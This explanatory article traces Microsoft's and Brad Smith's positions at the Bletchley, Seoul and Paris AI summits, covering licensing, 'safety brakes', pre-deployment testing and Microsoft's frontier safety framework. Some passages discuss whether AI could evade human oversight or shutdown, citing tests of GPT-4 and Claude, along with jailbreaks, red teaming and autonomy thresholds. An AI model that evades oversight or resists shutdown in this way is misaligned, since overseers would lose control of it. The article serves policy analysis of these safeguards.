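# Brad Smith and Microsoft at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

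## What Smith wanted from Bletchley Park and what was agreed there

Brad Smith, who joined Microsoft in 1993, is its vice chair and president and its main spokesperson on AI policy. Since 2023, much of the international debate on AI policy has taken place at a series of government summits. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in early 2026.

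The first summit was about frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. In 2023 the best known was GPT-4, from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, and sold access to GPT-4 through its own cloud service. So when Smith asked governments to require licences for such models, he was asking them to regulate a business in which Microsoft had a very large stake. The summit instead produced a non-binding plan for testing.

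### The licence and the brake

Smith set out the request in the Microsoft white paper *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) on 25 May 2023, about five months before the summit. Two of its five points are relevant here.

The larger was a licensing regime, under which a developer would need a government licence to build or release the most capable models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the US Congress for one the week before. Microsoft endorsed the call and wanted a new regulator to run the system. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have experts inside and outside the company test the model extensively before release. There would be checkpoints along the way and monitoring afterwards. Data centres would also need licences. The idea is that training or running such a model takes a great deal of specialised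 hardware, so a regulator can carry out checks at the data centre.

Smith proposed that the licence requirement depend at first on the computing power used to train a model, and soon after on the model's capabilities. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but he conceded that it was an imperfect guide and would not stay useful for long, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same hardware. A capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers a review, added safeguards or a halt) would last longer but be much harder to define.

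The other request was for safety brakes, Smith's term for controls that let people slow or stop an AI system, especially one that runs critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid or a water system. He took the idea from elevators. In 1854 Elisha Otis cut his elevator's cable above a crowd in New York, the brake caught the car, and the public began to trust elevators. For AI, the government would first define which systems are risky enough to need a brake. Developers would have to build it in, and operators would have to test it regularly. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have a second, separate way to stop it. Unlike a licence, which would apply to a model, the brake would apply to a particular use of AI, so an office assistant at a power company would not need one even if the program that balances the grid did.

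Smith himself raised the concern that a sufficiently capable system could work around the brake. He replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that neither could yet evade human oversight or make itself hard to shut down. Those tests covered two models from early 2023 and do not show that a brake would hold against a stronger one. Smith seems to have recognized this, since he went on to treat the uncertainty as a reason for licensing frontier models.

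### London, June 2023

Smith took these requests to London the following month. At a conference of techUK, the British technology trade association, he argued that a powerful model should have to pass a safety review before deployment, as an aeroplane, a bus or a car does. He said it "probably should get a licence", according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. Microsoft's own account of the speech, *‘Eyes wide open’*, also quotes him as saying that no country "should be willing to completely put its trust in a set of companies".

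Microsoft's attempt to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $69 billion explains little of why Smith asked for this. There was some reason to suspect a connection, because British regulators had blocked the purchase and Smith was also in London to rescue it. City AM reported that he met the finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, during the visit. But the white paper was already out, and Smith was making similar arguments in many other countries.

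A better objection is that licences protect the firms that already have them. Lucy Powell, then the Labour party's digital spokesperson, favoured licensing at the same conference but worried that it could shut out smaller companies and create monopolies. Smith's partial answer was that licensing would cover only a small number of frontier models, and that any data-centre operator that met the standards could qualify, whether or not it was a giant cloud company. This protects most small firms, but not a newcomer that wants to build its own frontier model, the kind Microsoft and OpenAI would have most reason to fear. Such a start-up would face the same regulator as Microsoft without the nearly 350 people Microsoft then had working on responsible AI.

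Later in June Smith spoke at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, at an event it held with Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute. The chair, Bronwen Maddox, asked whether he wanted to license people or companies. He said companies, joking that he had once failed a British driving test, so individuals should be left in peace for a while: "let's get the companies under control". That became his most quoted line, and City AM ran it as the headline *‘Get the companies under control!’* It reads less like a confession in the transcript, Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*, where Smith was explaining whom a licence should cover. But he did want national licensing for certain models and for AI that controls critical infrastructure, as well as an international agency.

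As an international model, Smith preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency whose origins go back to 1944, to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and which Altman had suggested. If ten countries each demand a different safety process for the same product, development slows down and, in Smith's experience, the conflicting demands also cause errors. Aviation avoids this through common standards, so an aircraft can fly from one country to another without being rebuilt. Smith repeated the point in November in a Microsoft report on Canada, arguing that an AI system certified as safe in one jurisdiction should be able to qualify as safe in another, according to Global News' *AI not an immediate existential threat but ‘safety brakes’ needed*.

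The analogy is good but incomplete. Aviation authorities can accept one another's certificates because they broadly agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy. Mutual recognition for frontier models would first require an agreed safety test and authorities with the power to certify models. In 2023 there was no such test, and neither Britain nor the United States had such an authority.

Tony Blair, the former prime minister, sat on the same panel and expected less. He thought the world would be lucky to get a new paradigm out of the summit, but hoped it would at least show politicians the size of the problem. Microsoft still supported a coordinated global licensing regime in the paper it published in late October for the summit, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

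### Two days at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who called the summit, gave the fullest account of how it came about, a friendly one, in the May 2026 *Tools and Weapons* podcast episode *AI's Mythos Moment*. Smith hosts the podcast, and Sunak was by then an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. As Sunak told it, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came to Downing Street together and warned him that the speed of their own progress had surprised them and would bring new risks. He decided that world leaders needed a dedicated meeting within six months, with the companies in the room. Some of his officials doubted that they could arrange it. His advisers then visited capitals and companies, and Smith remembered meeting them at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond.

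Smith described the first day as a "big tent", with a range of topics and breakout groups. The second day was smaller and ended with a roundtable of government and technology leaders, which Sunak chaired and Smith attended. Just before the roundtable, Sunak walked the technology executives around Bletchley Park's exhibits on wartime codebreaking.

The main product of the first day was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments backed, including those of the United States and China, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. The governments recognised the opportunities and risks of AI, agreed that frontier safety needs international cooperation, and placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of frontier models, though the Declaration has no legal force. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records support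 for a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

China's signature took some diplomacy. Smith recalled "questions and rumblings" about the invitation in some capitals, including Washington. Sunak said that leaving China out would have been the easiest choice. He consulted President Biden and senior American officials, and argued that rules for a technology that crosses borders must involve both of the countries that lead in it. He invited China to part of the summit and held separate sessions for a smaller group of like-minded countries. As a result, China signed the Declaration but is not a party to the second day's testing statement.

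### What the testing statement contains

That statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the outcome that bears most directly on Microsoft. It covers pre-deployment testing, which here means that a body outside the company tests a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The parties on the government side were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

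Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in public bodies that can test frontier models. They will plan to share results where they can do so safely, and to work towards common standards. They also recognise a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models before and after deployment. Companies took on less. Developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, and everyone present expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The statement doesn't commit any company to hand over a model, and it contains no list of models, deadline or penalty.

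The British government described the same afternoon more boldly in the Chair's Summary. The Chair's Summary says the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that Britain welcomed their commitments to work with its new institute on pre-deployment testing. In 2026 Sunak told Smith the companies had agreed that "they would share their models with these institutes before they were deployed", and Smith replied that Sunak had framed it well.

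Sunak was not making this up, since he told reporters much the same at the summit. Perrigo's (2023) *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, in TIME, reported that he had announced early access for governments but that "details were light". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* called the agreement non-binding and said it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. The companies may well have given firmer assurances in private, but the text that names Microsoft as a participant contains much less than the agreement Sunak remembers.

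Either version falls well short of what Smith had asked for, because a body that tests models by invitation cannot refuse a licence, as a regulator can, and has no remedy if a company withholds a model. Sunak wanted it that way. He told Smith that he had taken care to say the British institute was "not a regulator", because companies would more readily open their models to a technical body than to one that might use the results against them. His argument has some merit, since an invitation can work within months and a statute takes years, but the arrangement makes access depend on the companies' goodwill.

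Ideas similar to licences and safety brakes came up at Bletchley, though not under those names. The Chair's Summary lists more ambitious ideas for later summits. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was that developers should, in some circumstances, have to prove a model safe before deploying it, which is close to requiring a licence. A third was an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, which closely resembles Smith's safety brake. The summary does not attribute these ideas to anyone, so we cannot tell whether Smith argued for them.

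No public record of what Smith said at the roundtable has surfaced. The only available source is his written statement in the UK government's press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. He applauded an institute "with its own testing capacity for safety and security" and committed Microsoft to supporting it, but did not mention licences.

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain had set up four months earlier. It was the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists seven more within two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

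### "Before the problem arrives"

Participants at Bletchley had put loss of control over AI among the most pressing potential harms. Smith was less worried. Later in November he told The Canadian Press that Microsoft saw no risk "over the next decade" that AI would threaten humanity's existence, but he added, "let's solve this problem before the problem arrives". In the same interview, carried by Global News, he explained his confidence in an off switch by saying that in every film about such a threat, people end it by turning the technology off. On 30 November he was asked in Britain about rumours of a dangerous breakthrough at OpenAI. He said there was "absolutely no probability" of computers more powerful than people within 12 months and that this would take years if not decades, but that the time to focus on safety was now (Carrier Management, 2023).

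This is consistent, because people can install a brake long before they expect to need it. The weak part is the decade, since the interview contains no argument for it. The remark about films also assumes that people will be able to reach the switch, which those who worry about loss of control doubt.

Smith also praised voluntary codes that month. In Microsoft's report on Canada, he wrote that if countries could cooperate on a voluntary basis, they would "all move faster and with greater care and focus". He still supported Canada's efforts to regulate AI in the same report. But Bletchley produced a voluntary promise, and it is possible to check whether it was kept.

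### From the promise to the agreements of 2026

In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their models to the British institute had not yet given it pre-release access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, which relayed the report, did not name the four, so it is not evidence for or against Microsoft.

Other companies reached formal agreements first. Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the American institute by August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and the AI Security Institute has since said both gave it in-depth access to models and details of their safeguards. The frontier model Microsoft was selling at the time of Bletchley was OpenAI's, which may explain some of the delay, though Microsoft had joined the testing statement in its own name.

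Microsoft's own agreements came on 5 May 2026, two and a half years after the summit. The American one is with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, which signed with Google DeepMind and xAI at the same time. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can see what the models can do without them, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations under its various agreements. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the timing to officials' alarm at the hacking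 abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

The British agreement is narrower on its face. In the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the two sides agree to research how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. The announcement does not mention access to models before release. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers both agreements and describes joint work "to test Microsoft's frontier models", without saying whether the British tests would come before release. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would all give models to both institutes for pre-deployment testing, but the official announcements do not support that. Going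 by their wording, Microsoft clearly agreed to testing before release with the American center, while its agreement with the institute that Smith applauded at Bletchley is a research partnership.

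## The safety policies Microsoft published for Bletchley

Before the summit, the British government asked the leading AI developers, including Microsoft, to publish their existing safety policies. On 27 October 2023, five days before the meeting, the companies published their policies and the government released a guide to help outsiders judge them.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers nine areas. The first is responsible capability scaling, the government's name for a policy of strengthening safeguards, or halting, as models become more capable. Six areas came from voluntary commitments that Microsoft and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023: evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material, and research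 on risks. The government added two more, preventing misuse and controlling training data.

Capability scaling was the most demanding item. A company would decide in advance what risk it would not accept, such as a model that makes cyberattacks significantly more likely. It would then define thresholds specific enough for different people with the same evidence to agree on whether a model had crossed them. It would commit to particular safeguards for each threshold and prepare to pause if they were not ready. The UK government suggested setting thresholds deliberately low, so that a company would notice a dangerous ability before it fully developed. But the government made all of these measures optional, and it conceded that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to detect every risk reliably.

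### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) answered in a 24-page document, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. On the first page it told readers that for frontier models it "works closely with OpenAI", and that they should read the two companies' answers together. This was a fair description of the business, since the frontier models that Microsoft sold were OpenAI's. Few people at Microsoft could even look inside them. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, only a few teams had access to the code and the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. (Microsoft has since developed models of its own, and in September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for them, as reported by Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.)

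Microsoft's answer on capability scaling is most specific about the Deployment Safety Board, the joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviews frontier models before release. The companies established its processes in 2021, before any government asked for them. They also agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one goes to the board before it is first released or used in a product. Staff prepare a file for the board on how the companies identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. The board also investigates what the model can do. By October 2023, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

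However, Microsoft did not publish the thresholds or explain who sat on the board and whether the board could stop a release. Even if it had published them, the thresholds it described only trigger a review, and the result of the review is open. In the government's scheme, a company decides beforehand whether it will add a certain safeguard or stop when a model reaches a threshold. A review is still useful because somebody must at least look at the evidence, but a company could hold every review it promised and release every model anyway.

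Microsoft then did a second review without OpenAI, this time of the product, because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks, such as filters and limits on use. Microsoft could measure whether these safeguards worked. This review was also the part of the process that Microsoft alone controlled.

Smith co-chaired Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The Council brought together senior leaders with research, engineering and policy staff to settle difficult questions. Smith therefore shared responsibility for the company's internal rules as well as being its advocate on AI policy. Microsoft gave no example of a case the Council had decided, and did not explain how the Council and the Deployment Safety Board divided the work.

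The chapter on capability scaling ends by returning to licences. Microsoft argued that a global licensing regime could allow regular assessments of how developers look for early signs of danger, and that licence holders and regulators could act quickly on the findings. Microsoft may well be right, but the government had asked what limits the company set for itself, so it is strange that part of the reply was about limits a regulator might set later.

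### Bing Chat as the worked example

Microsoft was much more concrete about products. It organised its work under three headings from the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency: map, measure and manage. Its example was Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, which ran partly on GPT-4.

Mapping means finding out what can go wrong. Microsoft and OpenAI began by red teaming the model, and a mixed group of experts then red teamed Bing Chat over many rounds before a limited release. Some testers played attackers, while others used the chatbot as an ordinary person would, because it can also produce something harmful for a user with no bad intentions. Testers have to repeat prompts because a language model does not always give the same answer, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time.

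Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, so Microsoft developed measures of harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and "ungrounded" answers. An answer from Bing Chat counts as ungrounded if the source material does not support it, even if the answer is correct. Microsoft partly automated these measurements and updated them whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

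To manage the risks, Microsoft released Bing Chat in stages, linked answers to websites so that users could check them, and ran filters that could block harmful text. It also gave the model standing instructions on how to behave and limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift.

This is a sensible procedure for a chatbot, but it relies heavily on learning after release. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, openly acknowledged this in February 2023, saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark and criticises the approach. Testing with the public works fairly well for wrong or abusive answers, because users notice them and Microsoft can correct the product. It is a poor way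 to discover that a model can help somebody make a weapon, because the person who finds out has no reason to report it and the harm may be irreversible.

The division of labour was similar for images. OpenAI announced DALL-E 3, an image-generating model, in September 2023. According to *Progress with our AI commitments*, a Microsoft blog post that accompanied the policies, Microsoft's red team built on OpenAI's tests of the model, then worked with other experts to attack Microsoft's own product, Bing Image Creator.

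### Weights, bounties and data

A thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards, so the government had asked specifically how companies protect weights. Microsoft encrypted them in storage and, where applicable, in transit, and applied stricter controls to highly capable models. Staff could enter a data centre only with an approved reason and for a limited time. Microsoft had decades of security work to draw on, and its answer on protecting weights is longer and more definite than its answer on capability scaling.

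Microsoft had just launched a bounty programme that paid outsiders up to $15,000 for finding flaws in its AI products, beginning with Bing. Its existing bounties went up to $100,000 for cloud products and $250,000 for platforms. This gap gave skilled researchers a good financial reason to look elsewhere, though it does not prove that Microsoft cared less about AI flaws, since the programme was new.

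Microsoft's answer on training data largely missed the question. The government wanted companies to find and remove data likely to give a model dangerous abilities. Microsoft instead wrote about the quality and suitability of data sets, customers' privacy, tools that let websites opt out of data collection, and its offer to defend customers against copyright claims. These are real concerns, especially for a company that sells software to businesses, but addressing them would not keep instructions for making a pathogen out of a training set.

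### A score of 75%

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies of six companies with the government's guide. The 15 researchers, led from Cambridge, broke the guide into 42 practices. They gave a company two points if its policy clearly met a practice, one if it perhaps did and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people scored each item independently.

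The reviewers gave Microsoft 75%, or 63 points, a C. Anthropic scored highest, with 82%. Google DeepMind also scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent but wanted stronger protection of model weights, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access.

Microsoft lost the most points on capability scaling, where the reviewers found that it only referred to OpenAI's "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI had not finished that policy and, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted, had not made clear whether it would contain thresholds fixed in advance, safeguards for each threshold and preparations to pause. The reviewers' description is slightly unfair, because Microsoft's answer also included its Deployment Safety Board. But the board did not supply the missing thresholds, safeguards or preparations, at least not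 in public.

Microsoft's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. It is about one point out of 84, so changing a single score from "maybe" to "meets" would remove it. The scoring also gave every practice the same weight, so a company could make up for having no plan to pause a dangerous model by answering well on more routine matters. Microsoft, a large software company with long-established security procedures, had many good answers on those. The 75% measures how much of the government's list Microsoft's published policies covered, not how safe its models were.

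### What Soares and Gray made of it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to build smarter-than-human AI, thought the government's list was too weak. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, written with input from Matthew Gray, he judged every company's policy inadequate and would have given each an F. He objected in particular to letting developers keep scaling by default and stop only under certain conditions. He wanted an indefinite pause, with independent experts assessing the risk from each company. Someone who does not share his view of the danger need not accept the F. The relative rankings are more useful here, because Soares and Gray disagreed about Microsoft.

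In an early draft Soares placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind, whose answer he thought steered towards short-term concerns about bias. Gray, who had read the policies more closely, thought DeepMind's answers were as good as Microsoft's or better in all nine areas, and persuaded Soares to move DeepMind slightly ahead. Both men ended up ranking Microsoft fourth of six, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, though Gray put it far behind DeepMind. Soares does not seem to have revised the whole text to match, since he still wrote that Microsoft came close to paying lip service to the right ideals, or narrowly managed it, while DeepMind did not.

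Gray summarized Microsoft as "along for the ride with OpenAI". He thought the company cared mainly about keeping its servers secure and complying with the law. His main evidence was that Microsoft "never once brings up biorisks, catastrophes, nuclear risks", whereas DeepMind had said its models must not help assemble a bioweapon.

Gray's description of the text is wrong on biological risk. In its chapter on red teaming, Microsoft promised that outside experts would test for dangerous capabilities, "including related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". But that is one sentence in 24 pages, and it applies to new and highly capable models that Microsoft might train in future, not to the OpenAI models it was already selling. Gray was right about nuclear risk and catastrophe, since neither word appears. His larger point still holds, because Microsoft did not explain what it would do if a model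 turned out to be able to help with a biological attack.

Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents. He asked whether it mattered that one company offers at most $15,000 for a bug and another $20,000. He argued that unless a company gives an obviously foolish answer, a reviewer needs to look at its track record.

### The test in India

The best-known episode in the Deployment Safety Board's record happened before Microsoft wrote the document. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described it to the New York Times in June 2024 (Roose, 2024). He said that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports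 that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and the version of the article carried by the NZ Herald still contains that denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself, and Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial of new software on a limited group of users.) He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

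Roose wrote that Microsoft had thereby confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. It confirmed the important ones: that the test took place, that it used an early GPT-4 and that no review came first. In his reported remarks, Shaw did not address the claim that the board did nothing afterwards. The evidence for that claim is still what Kokotajlo heard and observed at OpenAI.

The later approval suggests that the companies themselves thought the test needed approval, and an approval given after members of the public have used the model cannot serve as a review before release. In Microsoft's defence, the trial was small and the model unfinished. The board's processes were also fairly new and may still have been changing, since Shaw attributed the approval of the first GPT-4 release, in early 2023, to a "predecessor" of the board. An early version of the model may not have reached the thresholds for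 review, but outsiders cannot check that because Microsoft has not published the thresholds in force at the time.

The omission from the October 2023 document is harder to excuse. Microsoft presented GPT-4 as having gone through the joint process but left out that people in India had received answers from an early version that had not. Shaw's first denial suggests that the people who spoke for Microsoft may not have known. That would clear them of deceit, but it would also mean that the company kept poor records of where it had deployed its most powerful model.

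There is some evidence that the joint board did not approve everything put to it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later discovered that it had approved only one. It is unclear from the summary whether the board had rejected the other two or had not yet considered them, so this is weak evidence of a veto. Altman had not told the directors about the test in India either.

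### The White House commitments two years on

Microsoft's Bletchley document was partly a progress report on the commitments it had made to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked them against public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Microsoft satisfied 22 of the 30, or 73.3%. It came fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). The average was 53%.

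Microsoft again did well on security, sharing the top score for protecting model weights, 66.7%, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. Microsoft missed the remaining third because the researchers found no programme for detecting insider threats. That may be a little harsh, since Microsoft had written in 2023 that it monitored its AI systems for internal and external threats, though it gave no details.

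Microsoft also missed two points that concern frontier safety more directly. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for red teaming that covered every danger named in the commitments, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. This supports Gray's complaint with evidence from a further year. Only those two companies got credit for sharing information with government, because they had testing agreements with the American institute. Microsoft had no comparable agreement until 2026.

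Microsoft did keep a more modest promise, made in July 2023, to publish an annual report on how it governs AI. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the second in the series, records that the first came out in May 2024.

A company may have done the work without publishing it, so a missing point in the study does not prove a broken promise. The study could also overlook a failure, because Wang and colleagues used only what each company had chosen to disclose. They left out press reports and leaks to be fair to all the companies. Microsoft's admission about India reached the public through a newspaper, and the test was older than the commitments, so it had no effect on the 73.3%.

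## Seoul, the promise to set limits and how Microsoft kept it

In its policies for Bletchley, Microsoft mentioned capability thresholds but did not reveal any. Less than seven months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, it promised to publish some and to explain what it would do if a model crossed them.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual session in which world leaders discussed innovation, inclusivity and the Bletchley commitments. On the second day, ministers met people from industry, universities and civil society to discuss sustainability, resilience and safety, the topic that had given the first summit its name.

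Smith seems to have played a small part. He contributed a written statement to the UK government's press release about the companies' promises, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but nothing in the release shows that he was in Seoul. He called the commitments "an important acknowledgement of how safety frameworks must help to address risks" at the frontier. He added that the industry must keep adapting its policies "to keep pace with science and societal expectations".

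Smith had asked for licences a year earlier, but his statement in the press release did not mention regulation. Yoshua Bengio wrote in the same release that the promises would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they could lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Smith's statement was only three sentences long, so the omission is poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

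### Eight promises and a deadline

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses under three outcomes.

Five clauses cover risk management. Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. Under clause II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitors how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate. Clause III covers the safeguards for keeping risks below the thresholds.

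Under Clause IV, each company promises to set out what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold, and to continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under Clause V, they should keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

The second outcome, accountability, has one clause, VI, under which a company assigns roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The third is transparency. Under clause VII, a company publishes how it is carrying out the other promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and shares more detail with governments. Under clause VIII, it explains how, "if at all", outsiders help judge its models, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

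Clause IV went further than anything Microsoft had signed at Bletchley, where the companies accepted a plan for testing without agreeing to any condition under which they would stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so a company that sets them high enough could honour the clause without ever stopping.

The commitments were also voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. The firmest obligation was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

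### How Microsoft's framework works

Microsoft did deliver. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out in February 2025, apparently on the 8th, just before the Paris summit. It tracks three abilities:

- helping somebody to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- helping somebody to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks;
- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research.

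The mention of nuclear weapons answered part of Matthew Gray's complaint about the 2023 document.

Microsoft screens models first because fully assessing every one would be wasteful. Under the 2025 version, it screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have such capabilities, and any model whose pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The screening measures six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, that Microsoft regards as precursors to dangerous ones. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since an easier test could not reveal a jump in ability. Staff run the screening during pre-training, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months.

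A model goes on to the full assessment only if it shows "frontier capabilities", which Microsoft defined as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. On a literal reading, a model that only matches the frontier does not need the full assessment. If a rival's model could already help an amateur shut down a power grid, Microsoft could train an equally capable and equally dangerous model without having to assess it fully. Microsoft might well do so anyway, but it did not promise to. The Seoul commitments apply to models that match the frontier as well as to those that exceed it.

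In the full assessment, testers try to bring out everything the model can do. Using resources like those a real attacker would have, they may fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task), improve their prompts, connect it to tools or set several copies to work together. They record their methods and any doubts about them, and involve outside experts "as appropriate". They then consider how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from models that anyone can download. The model is rated low, medium, high or critical for each tracked ability.

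On weapons, a model rates medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It rates high if it gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known threat, or gives an expert meaningful help with a new one. It rates critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. On autonomy, a model rates medium if it can do software tasks that take a person a few hours, and high if it can do several days' worth of general work. A critical model could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost.

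Microsoft can deploy a model under its ordinary responsible AI rules if the model is rated low or medium. A model rated high or critical needs further review and more safeguards until its rating falls to medium or below. Microsoft conceded that security for critical models still needed work, and listed only measures that this security would probably require, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave a network.

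The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft does not name them. Smith may well be one of the officers, since he still co-leads the Responsible AI Council, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). He would then have a say in whether Microsoft keeps a promise he publicly welcomed.

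Finally, if Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, "we will pause development and deployment" until safeguards catch up.

### Following one model through

Suppose a new Microsoft model, halfway through pre-training, does far better at advanced software engineering than any existing model. Staff notice this during screening and begin the full assessment. They fine-tune the model for hacking, give it an attacker's tools, and test whether it can find unknown flaws in software and chain them into a working attack. They conclude that someone of low to medium skill could use it to disrupt critical infrastructure, which that person could not do with existing tools. They therefore rate the model high for cyberattacks.

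Microsoft must now protect the weights from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. It encrypts them, lets only core researchers and the safety and security teams access them, and asks red teamers to try to steal them. To prevent misuse, it can train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, monitor customers for abuse, and release the model first to a small group of trusted users.

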